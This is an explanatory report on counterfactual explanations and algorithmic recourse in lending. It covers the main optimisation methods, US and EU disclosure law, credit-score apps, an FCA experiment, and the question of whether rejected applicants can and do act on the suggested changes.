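# Actionable counterfactual explanations: whether people make the suggested changes, and how to measure it

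## What a counterfactual explanation is, and the argument for acting on one

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a model's inputs that would have produced a different, desired output. For example, a bank might tell a rejected loan applicant that it would have lent to her if her credit card balance had been lower. Researchers in machine learning, law and philosophy took up these explanations in the late 2010s as a way for banks, employers and public agencies to account for decisions they had handed to statistical models. The explanations are appealing partly because they are short and require no knowledge of how the model works. They also look like advice, because an applicant who learns what would have changed the decision seems to learn what to do before applying again.

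Even if the statement is true, the advice helps the applicant only if she can make the change and does, the bank then responds as the explanation implied, and the loan benefits her. Dozens of methods now exist for computing counterfactual explanations, but computation alone cannot establish that these conditions hold.

### A model, its inputs and its threshold

A predictive model takes facts about a case, called inputs or features, and estimates something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay. Developers fit the model to records of past cases, and its output is usually a score. To turn the score into a decision, the institution must set a threshold, a cut-off between refusal and approval.

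A small invented lender makes a convenient example. It approves anyone who scores 0 or more on this formula:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.04 × credit utilisation − 1

Income is in thousands of dollars a year. Credit utilisation is the percentage of an applicant's total card limit that she currently owes, so someone who owes $6,000 on cards with a total limit of $10,000 has a utilisation of 60%. An applicant with an income of 40 and a utilisation of 60 scores 2 − 2.4 − 1 = −1.4, so the lender refuses her. Each extra $1,000 of income adds 0.05 to her score, so $28,000 more would bring it to 0. Each point off her utilisation adds 0.04, so a fall of 35 points, to 25%, would have the same effect. So would many combinations of the two, such as $14,000 more income and 17.5 points less utilisation.

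### The nearest input that changes the decision

With so many inputs that would have earned approval, an explanation needs a rule for picking one. The usual rule is to take the nearest. If x stands for the applicant's actual inputs, f for the scoring formula and d for a distance or cost function, the counterfactual x* is

x* = argmin d(x, x′), over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ 0

In words: among all inputs that the lender would have approved, find the one that differs least from the real ones. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the idea its standard form in machine learning. They wrote it as a single quantity for a computer to minimise over x′:

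λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises the gap between the new score and the target score y′, and the second penalises distance from the real inputs. The program solves for x′, raises the weight λ to penalise the gap more heavily, and solves again until the score is close enough to the target. Any software that can train the model can do this.

Everything then hangs on d. Wachter and colleagues suggested adding up the changes in all the features, each divided by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how widely people in the data differ on it:

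d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A change counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The sum also favours counterfactuals that alter few features, which are easier to put into a sentence. Suppose the deviation among the lender's applicants is $20,000 for income and 20 points for utilisation. The $28,000 income change then has a length of 28/20 = 1.4 and the 35-point utilisation change has a length of 35/20 = 1.75, so the nearest counterfactual is the pay rise. If the deviations are $15,000 and 25 points, the lengths are about 1.87 and 1.4, and the nearest counterfactual for the same applicant and model is the change in card utilisation.

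Ordinary straight-line distance is a worse measure. Minimising it would mean raising her income by about $17,100 and lowering her utilisation by 13.7 points. If the lender had recorded income in dollars instead of thousands, it would mean changing her income by only about four cents and lowering her card utilisation by almost the full 35 points.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average, law school entrance exam score and race, and searched for the inputs that would have given each student an average predicted grade. For one student with a grade-point average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3, straight-line distance produced a grade-point average of 8.4, which no student can have. The weighted distance left the grade-point average unchanged and produced an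 exam score of 34.9. They suggested starting with their distance and refining it for each task, and thought that several different counterfactuals would often help a person more than the single nearest one.

*Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) still describes the closest-point definition as a popular choice in research on recourse against model decisions, but adds that being the closest point is not enough to make a recommendation reasonable.

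### From explaining a decision to changing it

The 2017 paper came out of a dispute among scholars over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was about to take effect, gave people a legal right to an explanation of automated decisions. Wachter and colleagues argued that it created no binding right, but that organisations should explain their decisions anyway. Doing so did not require opening the "black box", because a person can use a fact about her income without knowing a neural network's weights.

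"Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" sets three aims for an explanation. It should help the person understand why the decision was made, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what she could change to get the decision she wants in future. In the paper's first example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told she would have got the loan on £45,000. This serves all three aims, because she learns that income mattered, can check whether the lender has her income right, and can look for better-paid work.

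A counterfactual can serve some of these aims but not others, as the law-school demonstration shows. For two Black students, the nearest counterfactual included being white. That helps people understand the model because it reveals a dependence on race, and it might support a complaint, but it is useless as advice.

In the same paper, Wachter and colleagues treated the inputs as independent of each other, partly because they had in mind a person checking her file for mistakes. Independence is a fair assumption for that purpose, since a clerical error in one entry doesn't affect the others. But someone who changes her actual income may change several other inputs along with it, and they conceded that such dependencies could make counterfactuals a worse guide to future behaviour.

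Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made acting the whole subject. Their paper, which they presented at a conference in January 2019, is the source of the word now standard in the field. Recourse is a person's ability to reverse an unfavourable model decision by changing things within their power. Their version of the search looks like the earlier one with a condition added:

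minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists how much the person changes each input, and f returns +1 for approval. A(x) is the set of actions open to someone who starts from x. It excludes impossible changes, such as lowering one's age, losing a doctorate or holding a fraction of a credit card. Suppose the loan applicant cannot earn more than $50,000 or bring her utilisation below 45%. The best score within her reach is 2.5 − 1.8 − 1 = −0.3, so she has no recourse. The unconstrained search would still return a correct counterfactual for her. For linear models like this lender's, Ustun and colleagues' software either finds the easiest action that would win approval or proves that none exists.

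"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" uses cost functions that measure how far a person must move relative to other people. One is the largest shift in percentile rank required on any feature, so a cost of 0.25 means the person must overtake a quarter of the population on at least one feature. The paper also proposes giving unsuccessful applicants a "flipset", a table of alternative changes with current and required values, such as cutting debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

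Ustun and colleagues used these tools to audit credit models. On records of 30,000 card holders, they varied a routine setting that controls how many features a model uses. Prediction errors hardly changed, but the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39 and some people lost recourse altogether. In another test, they trained a model on data that excluded anyone under 35. The median young adult then needed a shift of 66 percentiles to get approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on everyone. These results were all calculated from stored records, and no applicant attempted the changes. The researchers decided which features people could alter and used percentile ranks as a proxy for effort.

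Later writers separated explanation from advice more sharply. Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, distinguished the question "why was I rejected" from "what can I do", and argued that distance and effort are different quantities. The distance between two bank balances $500 apart is the same in either direction, but saving $500 is harder than spending it. They wanted recommendations that minimise effort, and observed that researchers often use the nearest counterfactual instead because it requires fewer assumptions about the world. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, proposed to supply those assumptions with a causal model of how one input affects another.

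### The argument for acting, premise by premise

The case for giving people counterfactual explanations as advice has five premises:

1. The recommended change flips the model's output.
2. The person can make the change.
3. The person does make it.
4. The decision is then the one she wanted.
5. She is better off.

Only the claim about the model's output holds by construction. The search looks for inputs on the approving side of the threshold, and anyone with access to the model can confirm the result by running it: 0.05 × 40 − 0.04 × 25 − 1 = 0. Approximate searches can miss slightly. When Wachter and colleagues aimed for a diabetes-risk score of 0.5, their method returned inputs that scored 0.51. But whoever runs the search can detect the error and correct it. The remaining premises concern the applicant, her circumstances and the lender's later conduct, so they have to be checked by observation.

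The loan applicant may not be able to make the suggested change. An extra $28,000 is a 70% pay rise for her. Bringing her utilisation down to 25% means finding $3,500 to pay down her cards, which may be easy or impossible depending on facts that the formula leaves out. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, pointed out that such explanations are useful only if a change in a feature's value maps clearly onto some real-world action. They found that the explanations required by US credit law rely on the same mapping. Lenders give these as reason codes, which are short ranked lists of the factors that counted most against an applicant, with no target values. Actionability is the degree to which a person can turn an explanation into steps they are able to take, so it depends on the person. A set like A(x) is better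 than no constraint, but it records a modeller's judgement about what people can do.

Uptake means that a person makes the recommended change, in whole or in part, after receiving the explanation. Neither optimisation problem contains a term for it. A cost function ranks the possible actions by difficulty but doesn't predict whether anyone will take the easiest one. According to studies cited in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026), people generally perceive counterfactual explanations as more actionable than lists of important features, but an applicant can see an explanation that way and still not act on it.

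A counterfactual explanation is valid if a person who makes the recommended change gets the decision they wanted. Technical papers often use "valid" more narrowly, to mean that the changed input flips the model's output. By the time the applicant pays the $3,500 and applies again, the lender may have a new model. If only the constant in its formula has changed, from −1 to −1.2, she now scores −0.2, and the lender refuses her again even though she did exactly what it told her. Because of this problem, Wachter and colleagues limited their claim to models that vary little over time or that the lender freezes for the individual. They also suggested that lenders could promise by contract to honour a counterfactual within a set period.

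The advice itself can also cause the model to change. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) analyses what happens when many applicants follow their recommendations. Their behaviour changes the statistical patterns in the data, and after the lender refits the model, applicants who made the recommended changes may fall short of the new threshold. Even if the model stays the same, following the recommendation doesn't guarantee approval because, as Ustun and colleagues noted, a person may unknowingly change another input that the explanation left out.

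An applicant can be approved for a loan without benefiting from it. The lender's model is meant to predict repayment, and its first refusal may have been right. Ustun and colleagues warned that if the recommended change wins someone a loan without making her better able to repay it, the explanation may have contributed to her default. An applicant who owes $6,000 can reach 25% utilisation by repaying $3,500, or by persuading her card companies to raise her limits from $10,000 to $24,000 without repaying anything. The formula gives both the same score, but only the repayment is improvement, a change to the quality the model is meant to predict. Raising the limits is gaming, which changes the model's output without changing that quality. An applicant can also benefit without being approved, since paying down her cards saves her interest.

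Each premise depends on the one before, so losses add up even when most are modest. In a hypothetical example, 100 unsuccessful applicants all receive a correct counterfactual explanation. Of these, 80 could make the change and 40 do, the lender approves 36 of the 40, and 30 of those end up better off. Only the drop from 80 to 40 is large, yet the advice has worked out for fewer than a third of its recipients. If some of the 30 would have paid off their cards without the explanation, it has helped even fewer. A real assessment needs actual figures for each of these steps.

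### Explanations that nobody acts on

Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply with an argument from the original paper. Wachter and colleagues wrote that counterfactuals help people see which data and variables influenced a past decision, whatever their value as guidance for future behaviour. An applicant who never changes her card balance may still understand her refusal better or find a reason to challenge it. On this view, low uptake counts against using the explanations to guide behaviour, but not against using them to understand or challenge decisions.

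This is logically right, but how far it supports counterfactual explanations depends on how well they do those other jobs, which is disputed. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish recourse, which aims at a future decision, from contestability, which aims at getting a past one revoked. They conclude that counterfactuals are an inefficient tool for detecting errors in data or computation. In the loan example, suppose the applicant's true utilisation is 20% but the lender's file wrongly has 60%. With the correct figure she would have scored 0.2 and got the loan. An explanation about utilisation would probably lead her to the mistake, but if the nearest counterfactual is the pay rise, she has no particular reason to check the card data. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own choosing.

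The explanation that best serves understanding may be one that nobody could act on. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, imagine a 65-year-old who is refused a loan mainly because of his age. It is true that he would have got the loan if he had been five to ten years younger, and also that he would have got it with $50,000 less debt and $20,000 more income. The second explanation gives him something to do but conceals the main reason for the refusal. They argue that institutions should put understanding first, and that explanations chosen for feasibility shift responsibility from the lender to the applicant. Their example is a problem for the defenders' reply even if one doesn't accept their whole argument. A lender that has filtered its explanations for actionability cannot simply justify them as aids to understanding when nobody acts, since the filter may have removed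 the explanation that would have conveyed most.

A further defence is that recourse is an ability, which can be worth having even if a person never uses it. Huang and Grote set out two philosophical accounts of why it matters. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano tie recourse to planning, because people can only pursue long-term goals if they can work out how institutions will respond to what they do. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien, drawing on the capability approach in ethics, value the real options a person has as well as what she does with them. An applicant who knows how to get the loan but decides she doesn't want it has lost nothing. This seems the strongest of the replies, but it removes only the need to assume that the person makes the change. She must still be able to make it, and the lender must still approve her if she does.

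## What rejected applicants are told in practice

Few rejected applicants receive a counterfactual explanation. Greene, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, observed that consumer-facing tools for explaining models "remain rare" despite the research on them. What applicants receive instead depends largely on the law where they live. Because so few receive counterfactual recommendations, evidence on whether people follow them is limited.

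### Adverse action notices in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act is a federal law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, implements it through Regulation B, which requires lenders to notify applicants of a decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal counts as an "adverse action", so the industry calls the letter an adverse action notice. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the part of Regulation B that covers these letters, the lender must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to request the reasons, and the lender has 30 days to answer. The lender must give the principal reasons, and cannot just write that she failed its internal standards or fell short of a qualifying score.

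These reasons are the reason codes described in the previous section, and they can be very terse. Under the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must be the real ones, so a lender that scores the age of an applicant's car must disclose that factor if it was a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

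The commentary describes two acceptable ways of picking reasons from a scoring model. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors on which she fell furthest behind. The two methods can rank the factors differently. In the invented lender's formula, an income of $40,000 adds 2 points to the applicant's score and a utilisation of 60% subtracts 2.4. Suppose people who only just pass average $50,000 and 35%, for 2.5 points and −1.4. She is 0.5 points behind them on income and 1 point behind on utilisation, so utilisation comes first. If all applicants average $60,000 and 50%, for 3 points and −2, she is 1 point behind on income and only 0.4 behind on utilisation, so income comes first. With only two inputs, the lender would probably report both, but with fifty inputs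 and room for four reasons, the choice of comparison can determine whether a factor is reported at all.

Neither method accounts for what the applicant could change, or by how much. The sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* have no place for a target value. One is a checklist of 23 reasons plus "other", with entries such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy". In another, the lender can tick a statement that the applicant's income is below its minimum requirement, but the form has no space to state that minimum. A lender that used a credit score must also disclose the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. An applicant may therefore receive one list for the lender's decision and another for her credit score, without learning what figure would have been enough for any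 item on either list.

Two of the other sample letters come closer to recourse. In one, the lender makes a counteroffer stating the terms on which it would lend, though this changes the loan rather than anything about the applicant. In the other, the lender tells the applicant that her application is incomplete, lists what is missing and sets a deadline. If she supplies the information in time, the lender must decide her case. Regulation B imposes no similar duty after a refusal. An applicant who fixes every problem listed in the refusal has to apply again, and the lender does not have to find out whether she tried.

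These notice requirements remain in place after recent changes to Regulation B. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB removed the test that let people challenge lending practices for their discriminatory effects, narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special-purpose credit programmes. Two community organisations sued over the changes in October, as Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, one of the groups representing them. Neither the three changes nor the lawsuit concerns the notices.

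The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* does, however, include two circulars that concerned notices, one from 2022 on credit decisions by complex algorithms and a later one on the sample forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency had warned in the 2022 circular that a lender could not use as an excuse that its technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. The regulation still requires specific and accurate reasons, so a lender with an opaque model has the same duty as before but less official help with meeting it.

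From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data it used to deny them a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that also cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review (PYMNTS, 2026, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*). Access to the data should help applicants whose files contain mistakes, but those whose files are correct still can't tell from it what the lender would have accepted.

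### The right to an explanation in the European Union

Article 15(1)(h) of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, if they ask for it. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the regulation creates no binding right to an explanation, but the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 that it does (case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*).

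SmarterArticles' blog post *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) describes the case of a customer, known as CK, whom an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract worth ten euros a month after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment firm, rated her credit standing as too low. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given her the information the GDPR requires. The Court of Justice then held that she was entitled to a description of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that let her understand which of her data the firm had used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor an account of every computational step would meet this standard.

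The judgment also comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations. The judges wrote that, for credit profiling of this kind, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. But they did not require firms to provide this explanation, and they did not ask for the smallest change or for one that the person could make.

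Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Someone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right could matter most when an employee made the final decision, since the GDPR provision mainly covers fully automated ones. Article 86 does not require the organisation to say what would have changed the outcome.

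Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for this class of system, to December 2027 at the latest, but proposed no new date for Article 86. The delay would also cover the rule that defines a high-risk system, so it is doubtful whether applicants could use the right before the delayed rules apply.

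### Score simulators and score apps

The credit score simulator is the closest thing to a counterfactual explanation that many people have used. A user picks a hypothetical change, such as paying off a card or opening a new account, and the software estimates her resulting score. This reverses the usual search, which starts from a desired outcome and looks for a change that would produce it. The simulator resembles Huang and Grote's proposal to let people test counterfactuals of their own choosing, except that it returns a score rather than a decision, and the user doesn't know any particular lender's threshold.

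A rejected applicant who checks her credit score in an app may not see the score her lender used. In 2021 the American non-profit Consumer Reports examined five popular credit-score apps (Credit Karma, Credit Sesame, Experian, myFICO and TransUnion). Credit Karma claimed 100 million users. The investigators enrolled in the services, read their terms, interviewed about 20 users and collected more than 300 written accounts. Every app except myFICO provided scores that could differ from those lenders actually use, and myFICO charged at least $19.95 a month for access to the specialised scores behind lending decisions. Many consumers have more than a hundred scores, so someone who follows an app's advice may raise the score it shows her without much changing the one her lender uses.

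The same four apps also promoted financial products as "personalized" advice or recommendations, while disclosing in the fine print that advertisers' payments could affect which offers users saw and where they appeared. Consumer Reports concluded that the products were not necessarily in the user's best interest. One user complained that the advice was always to take out more loans and cards, which helped her credit but led to more debt. A new card would also lower the loan applicant's utilisation even if she repaid nothing, and a company that earns commission on new cards has a reason to suggest one.

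Greene and colleagues proposed that companies let advertisers bid to place advertising of this sort alongside each explanation. They thought that companies had been slow to offer explanations partly because nobody had found a way to make money from them. A rejected job applicant might learn that knowing the programming language Python would have got her an interview, and see a relevant advertisement beside that explanation. They also warned of "spam explanations", which a company pads with unnecessary features because advertisers will pay for them. Someone who took a padded explanation as advice could spend months on a change they didn't need to make.

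### The Financial Conduct Authority's experiment

The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has no specific rule on how lenders should explain AI credit decisions, but its staff and two academics have tested some options on the public. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,860 adults through an online panel and randomly assigned each to one of four kinds of explanation. Participants all saw the same five invented credit card applications. They imagined that they were the applicant, accepted or challenged each decision, and earned money for correct answers.

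Two of the decisions were right, and the other three were wrongful refusals. In one, the algorithm used false data, a debt collection account that did not appear in the applicant's profile. In another, it relied entirely on a real collection account and disregarded an income of £180,000. In the last, it did not consider relevant facts such as an income of £280,000.

The control group saw all the data available to the algorithm, with its sources and the averages for past applicants. A second group saw only the features the algorithm had used, with their importance and direction. A third saw a combination of the two, and a fourth saw the combination plus the exact decision rule. In one example from *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), the algorithm accepts anyone with fewer than 0.5 collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the past 24 months, which in practice means none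 of either. The fourth version is closest to a counterfactual explanation, because a reader can work out from the rule what would have changed the decision.

| Correct judgements | All data (control) | Features used | Combination | Combination and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| False data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
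| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Explanations of the algorithm's logic helped slightly when the data were false but did considerable harm in other cases. Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw the logic checked whether the algorithm had followed it, but not whether it made sense. They present this as a hypothesis because they did not design the experiment to test mechanisms. Participants were largely unaware of the harm. In the control group, 72% felt confident about challenging a wrong decision, and that share was 4 to 6 percentage points higher in the groups that did worse.

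The two larger effects call for caution because the researchers scored answers against their own simplified model of who would miss a payment. A participant could reasonably think that a recent collection account justified refusing even a rich applicant, but that answer counted as an error. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

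The experiment measured how well people could spot a bad decision. Nobody applied for credit or tried to change anything about themselves, so it didn't measure whether people make the suggested changes. The results are relevant to the argument that counterfactual explanations help people contest decisions even if nobody acts on them. Someone planning to reapply needs the thresholds most, but adding them in this experiment made people worse at noticing that the decision was wrong.

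### Why lenders disclose so little, and who could observe uptake

Lenders and scoring companies have commercial reasons to tell applicants little. FICO and VantageScore, which dominate American credit scoring, treat their formulas as proprietary, and Consumer Reports found that they publish neither a complete list of factors nor the exact weights. The book chapter *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* notes that firms sometimes withhold explanations of their models deliberately and sometimes have technical trouble producing them. Lenders also fear that applicants who know the thresholds will game them. American law gives lenders little reason to disclose more, since one that properly uses the CFPB's sample forms has already met its duty to give reasons. Giving an exact target would add no legal protection, and a customer who met the target might treat it as a promise.

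Trade secrecy is a weaker defence in Europe. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a firm claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the individual's to decide what the firm must disclose.

Evidence on whether rejected applicants make the suggested changes would have to come from records that different organisations hold. The CFPB's *§ 1002.12 Record retention* requires a lender, for 25 months after notifying a consumer of its decision, to keep her application, the information it used to evaluate it and any written reasons it gave. These records show her circumstances when she applied and what the lender told her, but not what she did next. The lender learns that only if she comes back or is already its customer.

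Credit bureaus can see much more of what happens after a rejection. The three largest American bureaus each keep files on more than 200 million people, covering their debts, credit limits, repayment histories and the inquiries lenders make when someone applies for credit. A bureau could see the applicant's card balances fall or see her apply elsewhere, but it would not ordinarily know which reasons the first lender had given her. It might also miss a pay rise, because lenders usually get income from the applicant herself, as the invented lender in the FCA's experiment did. To study uptake, a researcher would need to link the lender's letters to the bureau's later files, and Regulation B doesn't require anyone to do so. The companies behind score apps may be in the best position to study uptake, since they choose which recommendations a user sees and then receive her updated credit data.

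## When a change of input is something a person can do

The invented lender would approve its applicant if she cut her card utilisation from 60% to 25%. Many researchers would call that change "actionable", but the word can mean several things. Singh, Miller and colleagues complained in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) that the field had no agreed definition and that researchers mostly went by intuition. It is useful to separate four questions: whether the input can vary at all, whether she can influence it, whether she can do so with sacrifices she would accept, and whether she knows the steps.

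Her credit utilisation changes whenever she uses a card or pays one off. Her age can only increase, and her birthplace can't change.

An input can also change without her having any say in it. If she works on a fixed pay scale, her income rises when her employer revises the scale. In their paper on causal recourse, Karimi and colleagues gave the example of a credit score, which nobody can set directly but which may rise after a change in salary or savings. They called such an input mutable but non-actionable, and noted that earlier work had treated mutability and actionability as the same property. A method that forbids any change to her credit score because she can't set it directly also rules out every plan that would raise it indirectly.

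A person can have influence over an input and still find that changing it costs too much. To reach 25% utilisation, she has to find $3,500. If she has the money in savings, she may think the loan is worth it. If she could find it only by missing several months' rent, she would still have influence over her utilisation, but no sensible adviser would tell her to lower it that way.

She may also have the money but not know which debt to pay down. Paying $3,500 off a car loan, for example, would leave her utilisation at 60%. She couldn't learn this from a refusal letter that lists "credit utilisation", even if the letter included the target of 25%.

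### Permitted actions and costs

The set of permitted actions, A(x), covers whether an input can vary and whether this person can influence it. For each input, a modeller specifies how far someone starting from x could move it. The rules can also link inputs. Karimi and colleagues' examples include a person who can't apply for credit while on a temporary visa, and a patient who can have heart surgery only after medication has controlled their blood pressure.

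A cost function then ranks the actions that the action set allows, but it sets no upper limit on cost. If the lowest-cost permitted action for the loan applicant is a $28,000 pay rise, the search returns it, however far beyond her reach it is. A modeller could add a limit, cost(a; x) ≤ b, where b is the highest cost she would accept to get the loan. But b depends on her and what she wants the money for, and her credit file doesn't contain it.

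Neither device provides steps to take. The solution is a list of numbers, which in her case might be zero for income and −35 for utilisation.

### When one change moves another input

Both devices also treat the inputs as separate dials, so that turning one leaves the rest where they were. Karimi and colleagues built an example to show what goes wrong when the dials are connected. A lender approves anyone for whom

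salary + 5 × bank balance ≥ $225,000

An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 comes to $200,000, which is $25,000 short. If she changes only one of the two, she needs $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in her balance, and the $5,000 is the smaller change.

Now suppose that people in her position save 30% of their salary:

bank balance = 0.3 × salary + u

Here u stands for whatever is particular to her. Causal recourse works out the consequences of an action in three steps. It first calculates u from her current figures, as 25,000 − 22,500 = 2,500. It then sets her salary to a new value, such as $85,000, and finally recalculates her balance as 25,500 + 2,500 = $28,000. Her total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = $225,000, which is exactly enough. Each extra dollar of salary adds $2.50 to her total, $1 directly and $1.50 through her savings, so a $10,000 raise closes a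 $25,000 gap.

Karimi and colleagues measured the size of an action, which they call its cost, as the change the person makes herself divided by the range of that input in the data. Changes that follow automatically are not counted. On this measure, the pay rise is about half the size of the extra saving. Ranges of $200,000 for salaries and $50,000 for balances would give that ratio. Saving $5,000 would then count as 5/50 = 0.10, and raising her salary by $10,000 as 10/200 = 0.05. But the pay rise also increases her balance by $3,000, so it moves her a total distance of 0.05 + 3/50 = 0.11 from where she started, compared with 0.10 for the saving. A search for the nearest approved input would therefore pick the saving, while a search for the smallest action would pick the pay rise.

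The example proves that the two searches can disagree. To conclude that the pay rise is also easier, we have to assume that moving any input by a twentieth of its range takes the same effort, and that the extra savings come with the rise without further effort. Many people would rather put aside $5,000 than try to get a $10,000 rise.

Ignoring the connections between inputs can also produce advice that fails. In another of the paper's examples, farmers learn that a higher rice paddy would give a better yield. But temperature drops by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so moving the paddy uphill could leave the predicted yield no better than before. Karimi and colleagues proved that, in general, changing only the inputs named in a counterfactual is guaranteed to reach it only if those inputs don't affect any others.

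They then tried the method on a set of German credit records, using gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938 over 24 months, the conventional search recommended waiting six years. The causal search recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which it predicted would also shorten the repayment period by two months. By the paper's measure, this took 42% less effort. Across 50 refused applicants, the conventional recommendations took on average 39% more effort than the causal ones under one type of model and 65% more under another. No applicants acted on the recommendations, and the percentages are in the method's own units of effort and rest on causal equations that the researchers estimated by fitting straight lines to the same records.

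The need for those equations is the main practical obstacle. Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2026) point out in *Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* that it isn't always feasible to recover the causal relations among inputs, so other methods use stand-ins such as plausibility. A counterfactual is plausible if its combination of values is reasonably common in the data. This is a much weaker requirement than that the person be able to make the change. The data may well contain someone just like the applicant but with a higher credit score, and she still can't change her score directly.

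### From inputs to actions

Even a correct causal model starts from the inputs, but people change inputs only through actions. This is the first objection Barocas and colleagues raise to explanations that pick out a few features. Someone who wants a higher income can look for a better-paid job, ask for a raise or work more hours, and each of these affects the rest of the application differently.

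Suppose the invented lender also gives 0.1 points for each year an applicant has spent in her current job, and changes the constant in its formula to −1.6. An applicant with six years in her job, an income of 40 and a utilisation of 60 still scores −1.4, so the lender tells her that $28,000 more income would have been enough. If she gets it by moving to a new employer, she loses her six years and scores 3.4 − 2.4 + 0 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the lender refuses her again. If she stays in her job for two more years, she needs only $24,000 more. The explanation was true, but it doesn't mention that the amount she needs depends on whether she changes jobs and how long she waits.

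Time complicates the advice further. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify either by earning $5,000 more or by spending another six months in his job. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he might as well wait. If he needs credit now and already has a better-paid job offer, mentioning income is more useful. People also can't set an input to an exact value. They approach it gradually and may fall short or overshoot, and in some models a step in the right direction doesn't always improve the result. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long would miss the target.

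Singh, Dourish and colleagues (2021), in *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications*, proposed "directive explanations", which give the counterfactual and a plan of actions for reaching it. They described the plan with a Markov decision process, a standard model for choosing actions under uncertainty. It specifies the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and the rewards and penalties along the way. The model can therefore account for an applicant who asks for a promotion and doesn't get it, a possibility that an ordinary counterfactual search leaves out.

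The same researchers asked 54 people playing loan officers which form of explanation they would rather give. The researchers took 15 cases from a model trained on records from Lending Club, an American loan platform, and wrote three explanations for each by hand. One gave only the counterfactual (for example, an income above $42,000), one added a specific action such as paying off a car loan, and one added a general action such as reducing total debt. Participants ranked the specific action first in 49% of rankings, the general one in 26% and the bare counterfactual in 25%.

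In one exception, the lender had refused a man called Evan because of his income, and the explanations suggested a promotion, a different job or a second one. Many participants found this condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. Another objected that Evan might not be able to increase his income at all. An explanation that names an action gives the applicant steps to take, but it also implies that he can take them. The participants were also choosing words for somebody else, so their rankings don't show whether a refused applicant would find a named action more useful.

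*Learning Actionable Counterfactual Explanations in Large State Spaces* (2024) searches over a list of real-world actions instead of inputs. Each action has a cost and a set of things it provides, and the goal is to find the lowest-cost combination that provides everything the person lacks. Suppose the loan applicant needs a higher income, a lower card balance and a deposit. A second job would provide the income and the lower balance at a cost of 5, selling her car would provide the lower balance and the deposit at a cost of 4, and a gift from her family would provide only the deposit at a cost of 2. The second job and the gift meet all three needs at a cost of 7, while the second job and the car would cost 9. This is the weighted set cover problem, which can become very slow to solve exactly as the list grows.

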